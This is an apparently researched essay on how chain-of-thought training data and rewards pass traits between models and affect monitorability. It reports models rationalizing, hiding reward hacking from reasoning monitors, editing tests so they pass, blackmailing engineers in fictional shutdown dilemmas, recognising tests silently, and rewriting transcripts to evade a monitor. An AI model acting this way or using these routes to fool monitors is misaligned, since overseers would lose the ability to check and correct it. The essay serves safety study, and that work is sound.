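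Training on model-generated data could raise a student's controllability. If the teacher follows instructions about its reasoning, and some training prompts contain such instructions, a student that imitates the traces learns to follow them too. Even without such prompts, the traces could still teach the student a less rigid way of writing.

Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026) found in *The First Few Tokens Matter* that rigid writing does account for much of the low controllability in some openly available models. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B began its reasoning with "Okay" with a probability of 99.89%, and Ai2's OLMo-3.1-32B-Think with a probability of 99.52%. An instruction about the reasoning lowered these figures only to 99.40% and 98.48%. Starting with "Okay" already breaks an instruction to write in capitals or in Spanish.

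Van Deventer and colleagues then stopped the models from opening with "Okay" or "Alright" and let them write the rest of the trace themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's average compliance rose from 0.078 to 0.254, and OLMo's from 0.029 to 0.225. Also adding an example of compliant reasoning to the prompt raised these averages to 0.490 and 0.374. So these models could control their reasoning considerably better than their original scores suggested, once they were stopped from opening with those words.

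This weakens the reassurance that OpenAI took from low scores in March. A model can leave a plan out of its reasoning without changing its first word, so a fixed opening gives little protection against concealment. Inheritance is also harder to study, because a student whose training traces open in many different ways might score higher on CoT-Control without having learned anything useful for concealment.

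### Some kinds of control go with better monitoring

Van Deventer and colleagues also compared controllability with monitorability across twelve models, using eight instructions of three kinds. The addition instructions were to put a marker before each sentence, put one after each sentence, or number the sentences. The style instructions were to write in Spanish, in capitals or in leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits. The suppression instructions were to leave out a given word or avoid the first person.

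Models that were good at one addition or style task were usually good at the others, with an average rank correlation of 0.61. (A rank correlation is 1 if two measures order the models identically, and −1 if they order them in reverse.) The two suppression tasks also correlated with each other, at 0.74. The average correlation between the two groups was −0.29, so a single controllability score combines abilities that vary separately.

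The table shows how each ability correlated with monitorability on two tests. In the first, a monitor had to identify which physics theorems the model had used. In the second, it had to detect the influence of a planted hint.

| Ability | Finding the theorems | Detecting the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and style (six tasks) | 0.29 to 0.74 | 0.01 to 0.43 |
| Leaving out a word | −0.55 | −0.35 |
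| Avoiding the first person | −0.37 | −0.13 |

A model that can number its sentences on request may simply be better at following instructions, and that could make its reasoning more orderly. The negative correlations are the worrying ones, because suppression is closer to what a model would need in order to hide something.

The evidence is thin, though. With twelve models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.59 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test, and none of the negative ones do. Most models scored close to the maximum on the theorem test, so small errors could change their ranking. The pattern also did not appear consistently on the other monitoring tests. On one about moral judgments, every kind of control correlated with better monitorability. Van Deventer and colleagues call their correlations descriptive and recommend reporting suppression separately.

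Correlations across existing models also can't predict the effect of training one of them to have more control over its chain of thought. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on restyled reasoning can lower monitorability even when no training example teaches concealment.

Astra's results give some reason to take this seriously outside experiments designed to produce it. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote substantially less, and its monitorability fell further when OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitor. Yet in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. So a model can behave better on average while becoming harder to check. In *GPT-6.2 Astra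 and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of the next version as better than Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests.

### Learning to rationalize

Some traits are visible in the reasoning text, and a student can learn them as it learns anything else there. One example is motivated reasoning, in which a model starts from a favored conclusion and generates arguments to justify it.

Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, used a teacher that had learned to favour gambles over guaranteed payoffs and sometimes rationalized its choices. It was a variant of Qwen3.5-9B. Koghuashvili fine-tuned six copies of the original Qwen3.5-9B on reasoning and answers, three from this teacher and three from the unmodified model for comparison. The prompts came in three versions:

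- dilemmas in which the model could choose either option
- dilemmas with a rule that required the guaranteed option
- 90% everyday tasks and 10% dilemmas with that rule

Students of the gamble-favouring teacher learned to rationalize breaking the rule. This could happen even with the first kind of prompt, where no answer broke any rule, so checking the answers would not have filtered any out. A Gemma model and DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama also became motivated reasoners, so the student doesn't have to be related to the teacher.

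Koghuashvili concludes from this that a developer who avoids reinforcement learning because it can produce motivated reasoning may still pass the habit to a new model by fine-tuning it on traces from a model trained that way. The experiment used a teacher with an exaggerated version of the trait, so it shows that transfer is possible but doesn't measure how much of a weaker habit would pass on. The teacher's preference for gambles was also in the training answers, so the reasoning text may not have been the only cause.

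### Right answers with suspect reasoning

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) kept answers that cheated out of the training data. The researchers gave a model programming problems that it could cheat on by writing code to satisfy a faulty test. They sampled responses with a system prompt that encouraged cheating, then discarded every response whose program cheated. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining responses with the system prompt removed.

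The trained model cheated more often than before, even though it had seen only honest solutions, because of the reasoning that came with them. The system prompt had led to traces that discussed the tests, and the possibility of passing them by cheating, more often before ending in an honest program. The model learned to think about cheating even without that prompt, and it sometimes cheated on new problems.

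A little arithmetic shows why an answer check can't be relied on to remove such reasoning. Let h stand for a suspect feature of a trace. Keeping only correct answers changes the odds of finding h in the data as follows:

odds of h after filtering = odds of h before × P(correct | h) / P(correct | no h)

Filtering for correct answers doesn't change the share of traces with a feature if those traces are correct as often as the rest. Suppose 30% of traces discuss how to fool the test, and 70% of these reach a correct answer, compared with 80% of the others. After filtering, about 27% of the remaining traces still discuss it. If thinking hard about the tests makes correct programs more likely, filtering will increase the share.

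Checking answers therefore removes a trait only to the extent that the trait causes wrong answers. Tone, reticence and a readiness to rationalize may cause very few wrong answers in mathematics, where developers collect many of their traces. Filtering on the reasoning text could catch some of these traits, if someone thought to look for them and could recognize them.

### Traits that a reader can't see

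Some traits can pass to a student through text that contains no recognizable sign of them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the same original model on the rest. This student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

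Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with reasoning text. The teacher was a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, so that it sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. It wrote out its reasoning for the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers, and had another model remove any whose reasoning looked at all misaligned. Students trained on the remaining traces still gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions more often than students of an ordinary teacher.

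Traits generally passed from teacher to student only if the two models shared initial weights or had base models that behaved alike, according to Bored Panda's *Scientists Taught AI To Love Owls, Then Discovered Something Disturbing*, which describes the version of the study published in *Nature* in April 2026.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared start matters. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small change that includes its love of owls. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

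Δ = η JᵀJδ

To see whether this step takes the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

δ · Δ = η ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The product is never negative, whatever the prompts are about, so learning to match the teacher's numbers can move the student's weights in the direction that made the teacher prefer owls. If the two models start from different weights, J differs between them and the product can have either sign. Cloud and colleagues prove a version of this result for a single small training step. The proof doesn't establish how much of any particular trait will pass to the student, which still has to be measured in experiments.

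A model that trains on its own traces always meets the condition that teacher and student share a base model, and so do many pipelines within one company. For instance, DeepSeek's cold start for R1 trained R1-Zero's own base model on rewritten R1-Zero traces, though the rewriting may have weakened any hidden signal. Distillation from a rival's model usually doesn't meet the condition.

Yu and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to students that started from an American model. On 76 pairs of questions, the teacher scored 45 points higher for censorship on politically sensitive Chinese topics than on matched controls, but the students were no more censored than before training. This may be partly because the teacher and students were unrelated, and because financial problems gave the teacher little occasion to display the censorship. The result is reassuring for this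 use of distillation, but it doesn't apply to a developer who trains a new model on its predecessor's traces.

Desirable traits can fail to pass to the student for the same reasons. OpenAI warns that a student can acquire a teacher's advanced abilities without the safeguards that govern how the teacher uses them. A teacher has no reason to refuse harmless programming tasks, so its traces on them show the skill but no refusals. Classifiers that run alongside the teacher don't appear in its text.

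### Teaching dispositions on purpose

Developers can also use reasoning text to instil a good disposition. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI did this as part of the safety training of its o-series reasoning models. A model trained only to be helpful received a request together with the relevant safety rules, and wrote reasoning that applied the rules to the request. A second model, which also had the rules, filtered out poor examples. OpenAI then deleted the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the first model on the reasoning and answers, so it had to learn to recall the rules and reason about them unprompted. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the judge that scored the answers wasn't shown the reasoning, so its scores didn't directly reward or penalise the reasoning.

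*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Some of the improvement may come from the models getting better at recognising tests, because after training they more often mentioned in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, and they behaved better when they did.

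The procedure is essentially the one that produced the reward hacker. In both cases the researchers sampled responses with an extra instruction s in the prompt, filtered them, and trained the model to write them without the instruction:

L = −log p(r | x), with r sampled from p(r | x, s)

Here x is the original prompt and r is the response, including its reasoning. The loss is lowest when the model's behaviour without s matches the behaviour in the filtered samples, which were generated with s. The model therefore learns to think about safety rules if s contains them, or about cheating if s encourages it, even when the filter has removed every sample that contains cheating.

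Anthropic used the same procedure to reduce "agentic misalignment", in which a model acting on its own does something seriously wrong in a fictional dilemma, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it chose the unethical option in three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

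| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, responses that behave well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, sampled with an instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In every example in the second row, the assistant declined to do wrong in a situation much like the test, but these examples helped surprisingly little. The instruction made the responses more likely to discuss the model's ethics and values, while the plainer responses often ignored the chance to misbehave. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that a model learns more from good reasons for an action than from the action alone.

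The advice data had less than 1/28 as many tokens as the larger set of dilemmas and differed much more from the test, because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. The quality of the advice data depended mostly on a final step in which Claude compared its draft with the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and rewrote it. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than later models.

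These results are only indirect evidence about reasoning text. Kutasov and colleagues turned extended thinking off in all these datasets, so the "reasoning" in the training data is the explanation Claude gives the user, not private reasoning before the answer. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of including reasons, since an instruction to reason ethically may improve a response in other ways. But the procedure is similar enough to deliberative alignment that a similar benefit from reasoning text is plausible.

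In the same study, Kutasov and colleagues also changed models' dispositions by training them on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AI systems behaving well, rather than on responses. A large set of these texts reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and similar improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning. This matters for reasoning traces too, because it suggests that later training doesn't necessarily erase dispositions a model picks up early from synthetic text.

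### From one generation to the next

Developers often cold-start a new model by fine-tuning it on an older model's reasoning traces. If those traces leave things out, the new model may learn to leave them out too. It may also pick up any reticence the older model acquired when its reasoning was accidentally exposed to rewards. The fine-tuning loss supports this conjecture because it trains the student to reproduce the traces as they are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it in 25% of its traces. A student that imitated those traces perfectly would mention the hints equally rarely, even if it would have mentioned them more often without the training.

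The evidence is stronger for some links in this chain than for others. Wang and colleagues' finding about model-generated data suggests that controllability passes from teacher to student, and Koghuashvili's experiment suggests that rationalization does too. Neither shows that a student becomes reticent because its teacher was. OpenAI's successive models have become harder to monitor. Inheritance could explain this, but so could better perplexity, architectures that need less written reasoning, and reinforcement learning on new tasks.

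Training on example responses doesn't always make a model more reticent. In Dhoot's study of OLMo-3, the version that had just gone through supervised fine-tuning concealed the influence of hints least often of the four versions. Kopiczko and colleagues' student models learned from a teacher's actions but kept their own style of reasoning, so a developer may be able to pass on a teacher's skills without its reasoning habits. It is still an open question whether subtler traits would pass through the actions, particularly when teacher and student start from the same model.

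A direct test would fine-tune two copies of one base model, one on traces from an open teacher and the other on traces from a reticent one, with the same problems and final answers. Both copies would then go through identical reinforcement learning before a monitor read their reasoning. Repeating this for several generations, with each student becoming the next teacher, would show whether reticence fades, stays constant or builds up. A build-up would be the hardest to notice in practice, because each model would look much like the one before it and the answers would remain correct.

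## When a filter or a reward reads the reasoning

A developer who doesn't want a new model to pick up an older model's bad habits can read the older model's traces and discard any that show those habits. This only removes habits that the model has put into words. If the model misbehaves in several traces but mentions it in only some, the developer is more likely to keep the others, and the new model learns to write like them.

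### Filtering out admissions

Suppose a developer has 1,000 traces from programming problems, and the model cheated in 100 of them. The reasoning mentions the cheating in 80 of those 100. A filter that reads the reasoning removes 95% of these 80 traces, or 76, and none of the other 20. A second filter looks only at behaviour, for example by running hidden tests on the programs. It catches 70% of the cheating, whether or not the reasoning mentions it.

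| Filter | Traces left | Open cheating | Silent cheating | Cheating, as a share of traces | Silent share of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 10% | 20% |
| On the reasoning | 924 | 4 | 20 | 2.6% | 83% |
| On the behaviour | 930 | 24 | 6 | 3.2% | 20% |

These numbers are only an illustration. A real filter would also discard some honest traces and catch some silent cheating. But the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact figures. If a filter keeps silent cheating with probability k_s and open cheating with probability k_o, then among the cheating traces

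odds of silence after = odds of silence before × k_s / k_o

For the filter on the reasoning, this gives a ratio of 20/80 × 1/0.05 = 5, so the silent share is 83%. For the filter on behaviour, k_s / k_o is 1, so the silent share stays the same however much cheating the filter misses.

Whether the filter on the reasoning is worth using depends on whether the new model will be monitored. This comparison assumes that the model cheats at the same rate as in its training data. If nobody monitors it, the filter reduces its cheating from 10% to 2.6%. If a monitor reads its reasoning and blocks any cheating it finds there, the filter achieves almost nothing, because it removes only cheating that the monitor would have stopped anyway. Silent cheating makes up 2.0% of the data before filtering and 2.2% afterwards. The filter also makes the reasoning a worse guide to how often the model cheats, since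 admissions fall by about 95% and cheating by only 74%.

Some bad habits appear only in the reasoning, so a filter on behaviour would miss them. In the experiment where training on honest solutions produced a reward hacker, the programs were fine and only the reasoning contained thoughts about cheating. Filtering on the reasoning is easier to justify in such cases, especially if the developer can test the trained model's behaviour separately.

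Anthropic discloses in its 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview that it fine-tuned the model partly on transcripts from earlier models, and that it had screened some of those transcripts using filters with access to the reasoning.

### Repeated pressure

Filtering the traces once can't create new silent cheating. The example has 20 silent traces both before and after filtering. But a training loop that samples from the updated model in every round can make silent cheating more common.

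Suppose a trace must now also pass the visible tests. All the cheating traces pass, but only 40% of the honest ones do. The first round keeps 360 honest traces, 4 open cheats and 20 silent ones, so cheating makes up about 6% of the new data. If each new model reproduces the mix it was trained on and honest attempts keep succeeding 40% of the time, silent cheating makes up 26% of the data after three rounds and 68% after five. In practice, training also makes honest attempts more successful, which slows this growth and may prevent it, so experiments are needed to determine which effect is stronger.

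Baker, Huizinga and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind at OpenAI and reported it in March 2025 in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They gave a model small code repositories to repair and rewarded it if every test passed. The prompt prohibited editing the tests, but the software allowed it. The researchers counted a solution as cheating if it passed the tests as edited by the model but failed the original ones. GPT-4o monitored the model by reading only its reasoning.

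When the reward depended only on the tests, the model learned to cheat and wrote openly about it. Halfway through training, the monitor caught almost every case. A second model earned the reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. Early in training, this model produced more genuine solutions than the first and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, cheating that the monitor didn't flag began to rise quickly. The second model still cheated less overall than the first, but it cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it. In one example, the model considers a few strategies and which files to look at in its reasoning, then edits a test so that it passes trivially.

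This shows that a reward can train a model to hide its cheating, but the setting made hiding easy. Baker and colleagues point out that such simple cheating could succeed only because the monitor wasn't given the model's actions. They expect more complex cheating to be harder to hide, because the model may need to write out its plan. But the second model learned to evade a valuable monitor. During the training of a more advanced OpenAI model, a monitor given both the reasoning and the actions caught 95% of two widespread forms of cheating, while one given only the actions caught 60%.

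To get the early gain by applying light pressure and stopping in time, a developer needs a measure of cheating that doesn't rely on the reasoning. Baker and colleagues had one because they designed the tasks to provide it, and they warn that a developer may not have one for more complex tasks. Without it, the second model would have looked like a success throughout, because the monitor stopped raising alarms.

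### How much pressure it takes

A test in Anthropic's risk update roughly indicates how much repetition matters. The company took transcripts of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to avoid detection. With one attempt, detection rates fell by between 1% and 60%, but the monitor still flagged every type of cheating often enough to count as a severe issue. When Mythos Preview could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the types fell below that threshold. Rewriting a transcript differs from training a model, and Anthropic considers the second setting unrealistically hard because the company doesn't train against this monitor. Still, the result is consistent with the OpenAI experiment, where the monitor also worked at first but failed under sustained feedback.

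The direction of the pressure matters as well as its strength. Hase and Potts, and Anwar and colleagues, also score the reasoning, but their methods reward traces that help a reader predict the output. One can check any reward or filter by comparing its scores for two traces with the same behaviour, one that discloses the behaviour and one that doesn't. The reward in the OpenAI experiment gives the higher score to the trace that doesn't disclose it, while Hase and Potts's reward gives the higher score to the one that does, at least for the kinds of influence their reward covers.

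Even fixing the training tasks can slightly favour exploits that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning. OpenAI used its monitor's alarms to find flaws that models were exploiting, then fixed them. Baker and colleagues note that this leaves in place any flaw that a model exploits without mentioning it, so training can keep reinforcing that behaviour. They had found no evidence of this effect. The risk seems worth taking, since the alternative is to leave known flaws in place.

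### Accidental exposure at Anthropic

A developer can also put pressure on the reasoning by mistake. Anthropic reports that a technical error gave the code that computes rewards access to Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The error was confined to operating a computer through its graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

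Redwood Research lists two earlier incidents. A separate error exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed to the reward, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this. Its position was clear by December 2025, since Anthropic (2025) amended the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to say that it had still not trained on the model's chain of thought.

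Exposure does harm only if the reasoning changes the reward. In the comments on the Alignment Forum's copy of Redwood's post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, one reader argues that the reasoning wouldn't have changed the reward here, because the reward for an office task depends on whether the model completed it. Another replies that a reward model often also applies general rules of conduct, and would naturally give a lower score to a stated intention to cheat. Anthropic reports that the code included preference models in some cases, which gives the second reader some support. A preference model is a language model trained to score responses, and anything in the text it receives can affect the score.

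Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview, but thinks it's plausible that it affected the model's ability to keep secrets. In SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without a monitor noticing, the success rate in transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors, so the error may not be the cause. More reassuringly, the model did just as well on mathematics problems when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, so it wasn't relying on a hidden code in the wording.

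Redwood Research argues that a few hours of checking would have revealed the problem. If 8% of episodes expose the reasoning, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them more than 99.9% of the time. If an error affects only 0.01% of episodes, a sample of that size will include an affected episode about 1% of the time. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the reasoning in random episodes and checks whether the reward changes.

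According to Webull, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) estimates that reasoning still leaked into the reward calculation in at least 2.7% of episodes for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. New controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a reviewer would have to inspect about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of finding an affected one, so the controls will have to be largely automatic.

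### Accidental grading at OpenAI

In its post about Anthropic, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure. OpenAI then built an automated system to detect the problem, ran it on past training runs, and found that OpenAI had made the same kind of mistake. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account, which Redwood saw in draft. Some of the language models that graded responses during reinforcement learning could read the reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task).

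OpenAI concluded that the effect was unlikely to be substantial. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same monitorability score, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agrees, but shows how these tests could have missed a serious effect. OpenAI compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that didn't, and found that they agreed about as often as two graders with slightly different prompts. If differently worded prompts produce disagreement in, say, 3% of cases, the comparison can't rule out that the reasoning changes the score in another 1%. An effect could also be rare but consistent. Suppose a model mentions a wish to gain power in 0.1% of the affected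 trajectories, and the grader marks it down only then. The penalty would apply to about 15 trajectories in every million. (Redwood's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) In a training run of ten trillion tokens, a size Redwood offers only as a possibility, that would be about 150 million tokens. That is perhaps enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such wishes, and its overall monitorability score might not change.

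OpenAI's account also includes experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. Various amounts of reinforcement learning did not change the properties it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments graded the reasoning in more samples than the accident had affected in any released model. These results limit what one can infer from Baker and colleagues' experiment, where the monitor's verdict could decide the reward on every attempt. Redwood Research finds the new evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, but expects different properties to change at different speeds. It would like to see the same experiments on rare mentions of bad intentions, and estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed such mentions.

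That reading seems reasonable. OpenAI's tests would probably have detected the effects of a strong penalty on open reasoning, but they might have missed a model that learned to leave out one rare and alarming kind of statement, the kind a safety team would most want to see.

### Whether the accidents explain reticent reasoning

Claude models sometimes leave important things out of their reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, tools for reading a model's internal states found signs that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested, though it had not written this in its reasoning.

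Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put much less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do, and that this comes largely from parts of Anthropic's training other than the accidents. In its view, Claude doesn't sharply separate its reasoning from its output and sometimes thinks in the output, where ordinary rewards apply, and what it learns there carries over to its reasoning. The traces used for the first round of fine-tuning may also contain examples in which a model clearly worked something out without writing it down.

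Anthropic's risk update says both routes may have influenced Mythos Preview. The model occasionally writes text in its replies that resembles its private reasoning, so training on the replies could make the reasoning more "user-friendly" and less likely to mention secrets. Anthropic also started the model off on transcripts from earlier Claude models, which had started from still earlier ones, back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If each generation learned that habit from the one before, a reward that Anthropic stopped using several generations ago could still affect what Mythos Preview writes.

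Nobody has published an experiment that separates these causes, and Redwood Research presents its view as a guess. It makes a similar point about OpenAI, where it thinks spillover and fine-tuning on earlier models' output could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. It therefore thinks companies and activists would be mistaken to focus too heavily on keeping graders away from the reasoning. But exposure to graders is easy to define and test for, unlike the other two causes.

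### Reasons to read the reasoning anyway

Developers also have good reasons to reward or filter reasoning text deliberately, such as making it readable. DeepSeek, for example, rewarded reasoning for its share of words in the target language. Without this reward, the reasoning mixed languages more and more as training went on. DeepSeek reports that the reward slightly lowered performance. In a test on its 7-billion-parameter distilled model, mathematics scores held steady and programming scores fell a little.

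This reward passes the check of comparing two traces with the same behaviour, because an English trace that admits to cheating scores as well as one that hides it. It also makes the reasoning easier to monitor for a reader who knows only one language. The small loss in accuracy suggests that switching languages occasionally helped the model.

A reward on the reasoning can still affect training more than its size suggests. Suppose all 16 of a model's responses to a problem are correct, but half are entirely in English and half contain 10% Chinese words. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the language score is added to it, the totals are 2.0 and 1.9. The group's standard deviation is only 0.05, so GRPO turns these totals into advantages of +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if all 16 responses were in English and half had wrong answers. When the answers are equally good, any small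 remaining difference in reward supplies the entire training signal. This is harmless if the difference is in language, but it would be more worrying if a grader scored frank reasoning slightly lower.

DeepSeek's harmlessness reward is harder to defend. R1's users can read its reasoning, and a model may write out dangerous details there before refusing. The reward discourages this, but it can also favour a trace that doesn't mention a harmful intention over one that does, even if the model goes on to do the same thing. Baker and colleagues suggest showing users summaries instead, which would work for a model that only its developer runs. But DeepSeek published R1's weights, and anyone who downloads them can read the raw text, so summaries would have protected only users of DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek used the reward late and briefly, which at least limited the pressure on the reasoning.

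A filter that reads the reasoning can also remove lucky guesses, which an answer check lets through. In the earlier example with four-option questions, lucky guesses made up 37% of the correct traces when the model reasoned soundly 30% of the time, and 96% when it did so 1% of the time. A filter that removed 90% of the guesses and kept all the sound traces would reduce these shares to about 6% and 71%. This would nearly solve the problem on the easier questions, but most of the traces kept on the harder ones would still be guesses.

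The filter would also remove the honest guesses and keep the rationalized ones, because "I don't know, so I'll pick B" is easier to recognise as a guess than an invented argument for B. A model trained on the remaining traces would learn to argue for answers it had no grounds for. Checking calculations with a program, as Yuan and colleagues did, carries less of this risk, because a wrong sum fails the check however convincing the surrounding text is.

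## What developers do, and the reasons they give

Most developers that publish their training recipes fine-tune on reasoning text and filter it in some way, and a few also use a reward that depends on it. The first six models in this table date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones, so those rows are a historical record. MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI are Chinese developers.

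| Developer and model | Fine-tuning on reasoning text | Rewards that read it | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R1 | Cold start and rejection sampling; drops wrong answers, mixed languages, long paragraphs and blocks of code | Language and harmlessness | Whether the language model that judged some samples read the reasoning |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 | Cold start; drops guesswork, unintelligible text and reasoning that contradicts its answer | Not stated | Whether preference training covered the reasoning |
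| MiniMax, M1 | Cold start on long traces | A reward model scores it on general tasks | How MiniMax prepared the cold-start traces |
| NVIDIA, Llama Nemotron | Long traces, mixed with tasks that need no reasoning | Not stated | Whether the reward for general chat read the reasoning |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | Cold start | A heavy penalty on length | Whether the model that graded general responses read the reasoning |
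| Zhipu AI, GLM-4.5 | Distils three specialist models into one | Not stated | What pressure each specialist's reasoning was under |
| OpenAI, reasoning models | Reasoning about safety rules, filtered by a model that has the rules | None intended; some graders read it by accident | Details of GPT-6 Astra's architecture |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Transcripts from earlier models, some screened by filters that could read the reasoning | None intended; an error exposed it in about 8% of episodes | How much the error changed the model |

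Most of these filters serve readability, but Qwen's also removes some of the bad reasoning that an answer check lets through.

When MiniMax rewarded the reasoning text, its reward model gave higher scores to longer reasoning, and the model in training exploited this by writing more. MiniMax had to watch for the problem throughout training and recalibrate the reward model whenever it appeared. Moonshot penalized length so heavily that Kimi K2 reasons for a paragraph at most. The penalty doesn't depend on what the text contains, but a model with so little room has to leave out most of its steps.

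Zhipu trained separate specialists for reasoning, chat and agent work before merging them, and NVIDIA has since done something similar, using many teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. A model built this way may have learned mathematical reasoning from one teacher and agent reasoning from another. Its monitorability on mathematics problems could then be a poor predictor of its monitorability in agent work, where monitoring matters more.

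### What the leading American companies disclose

OpenAI's rule is that graders in reinforcement learning shouldn't see the model's reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning may learn to write misleading reasoning. OpenAI gives this reason in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, which describes occasions when graders did see the reasoning. Its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the reasoning text as a private space where nothing the model thinks can reduce its reward.

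This rule covers rewards but not fine-tuning. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini says the models can reason about its safety policies because of deliberative alignment, which fine-tunes a model on selected reasoning. No grader penalises the model for undesirable reasoning, but the training examples still show it what OpenAI would like it to think about. Yong and colleagues found that restyled reasoning can lower monitorability, which is a reason not to assume that fine-tuning is harmless just because it involves no reward.

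Since its agents attacked Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company measures monitorability during training and before deployment, and each model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, and gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it held back.

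Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose. They looked for five items:

- access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and to details of the architecture
- how easily a person can follow the text
- how faithful it is
- how much harmful behaviour gets past a monitor
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the actions alone

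Each of the five items had appeared in at least one company's reports, but no company had reported all five. Because each company mostly uses its own private tests, outsiders can't easily compare the results. None of the items concerns training data, so a company could report all five without revealing whether its new model was trained on an older model's traces.

Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind finds its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, more challenging to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning is still legible and shows no spontaneous obfuscation. Google's statement gives no evidence about whether training data caused the decline in monitorability.

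### Accuracy and its price

Developers who include reasoning text do so mainly because it raises accuracy cheaply. A dataset from China illustrates a realistic size for such a training set. According to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, a November 2026 Reuters investigation, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

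Suppose each of 10,750 examples has a 100-token question, 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer. These lengths are invented. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The table assumes a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour.

| One pass through the data | With reasoning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per example | 4,150 | 150 |
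| Tokens in total | 44.6 million | 1.6 million |
| Storage, at 4 bytes per token | 178 MB | 6 MB |
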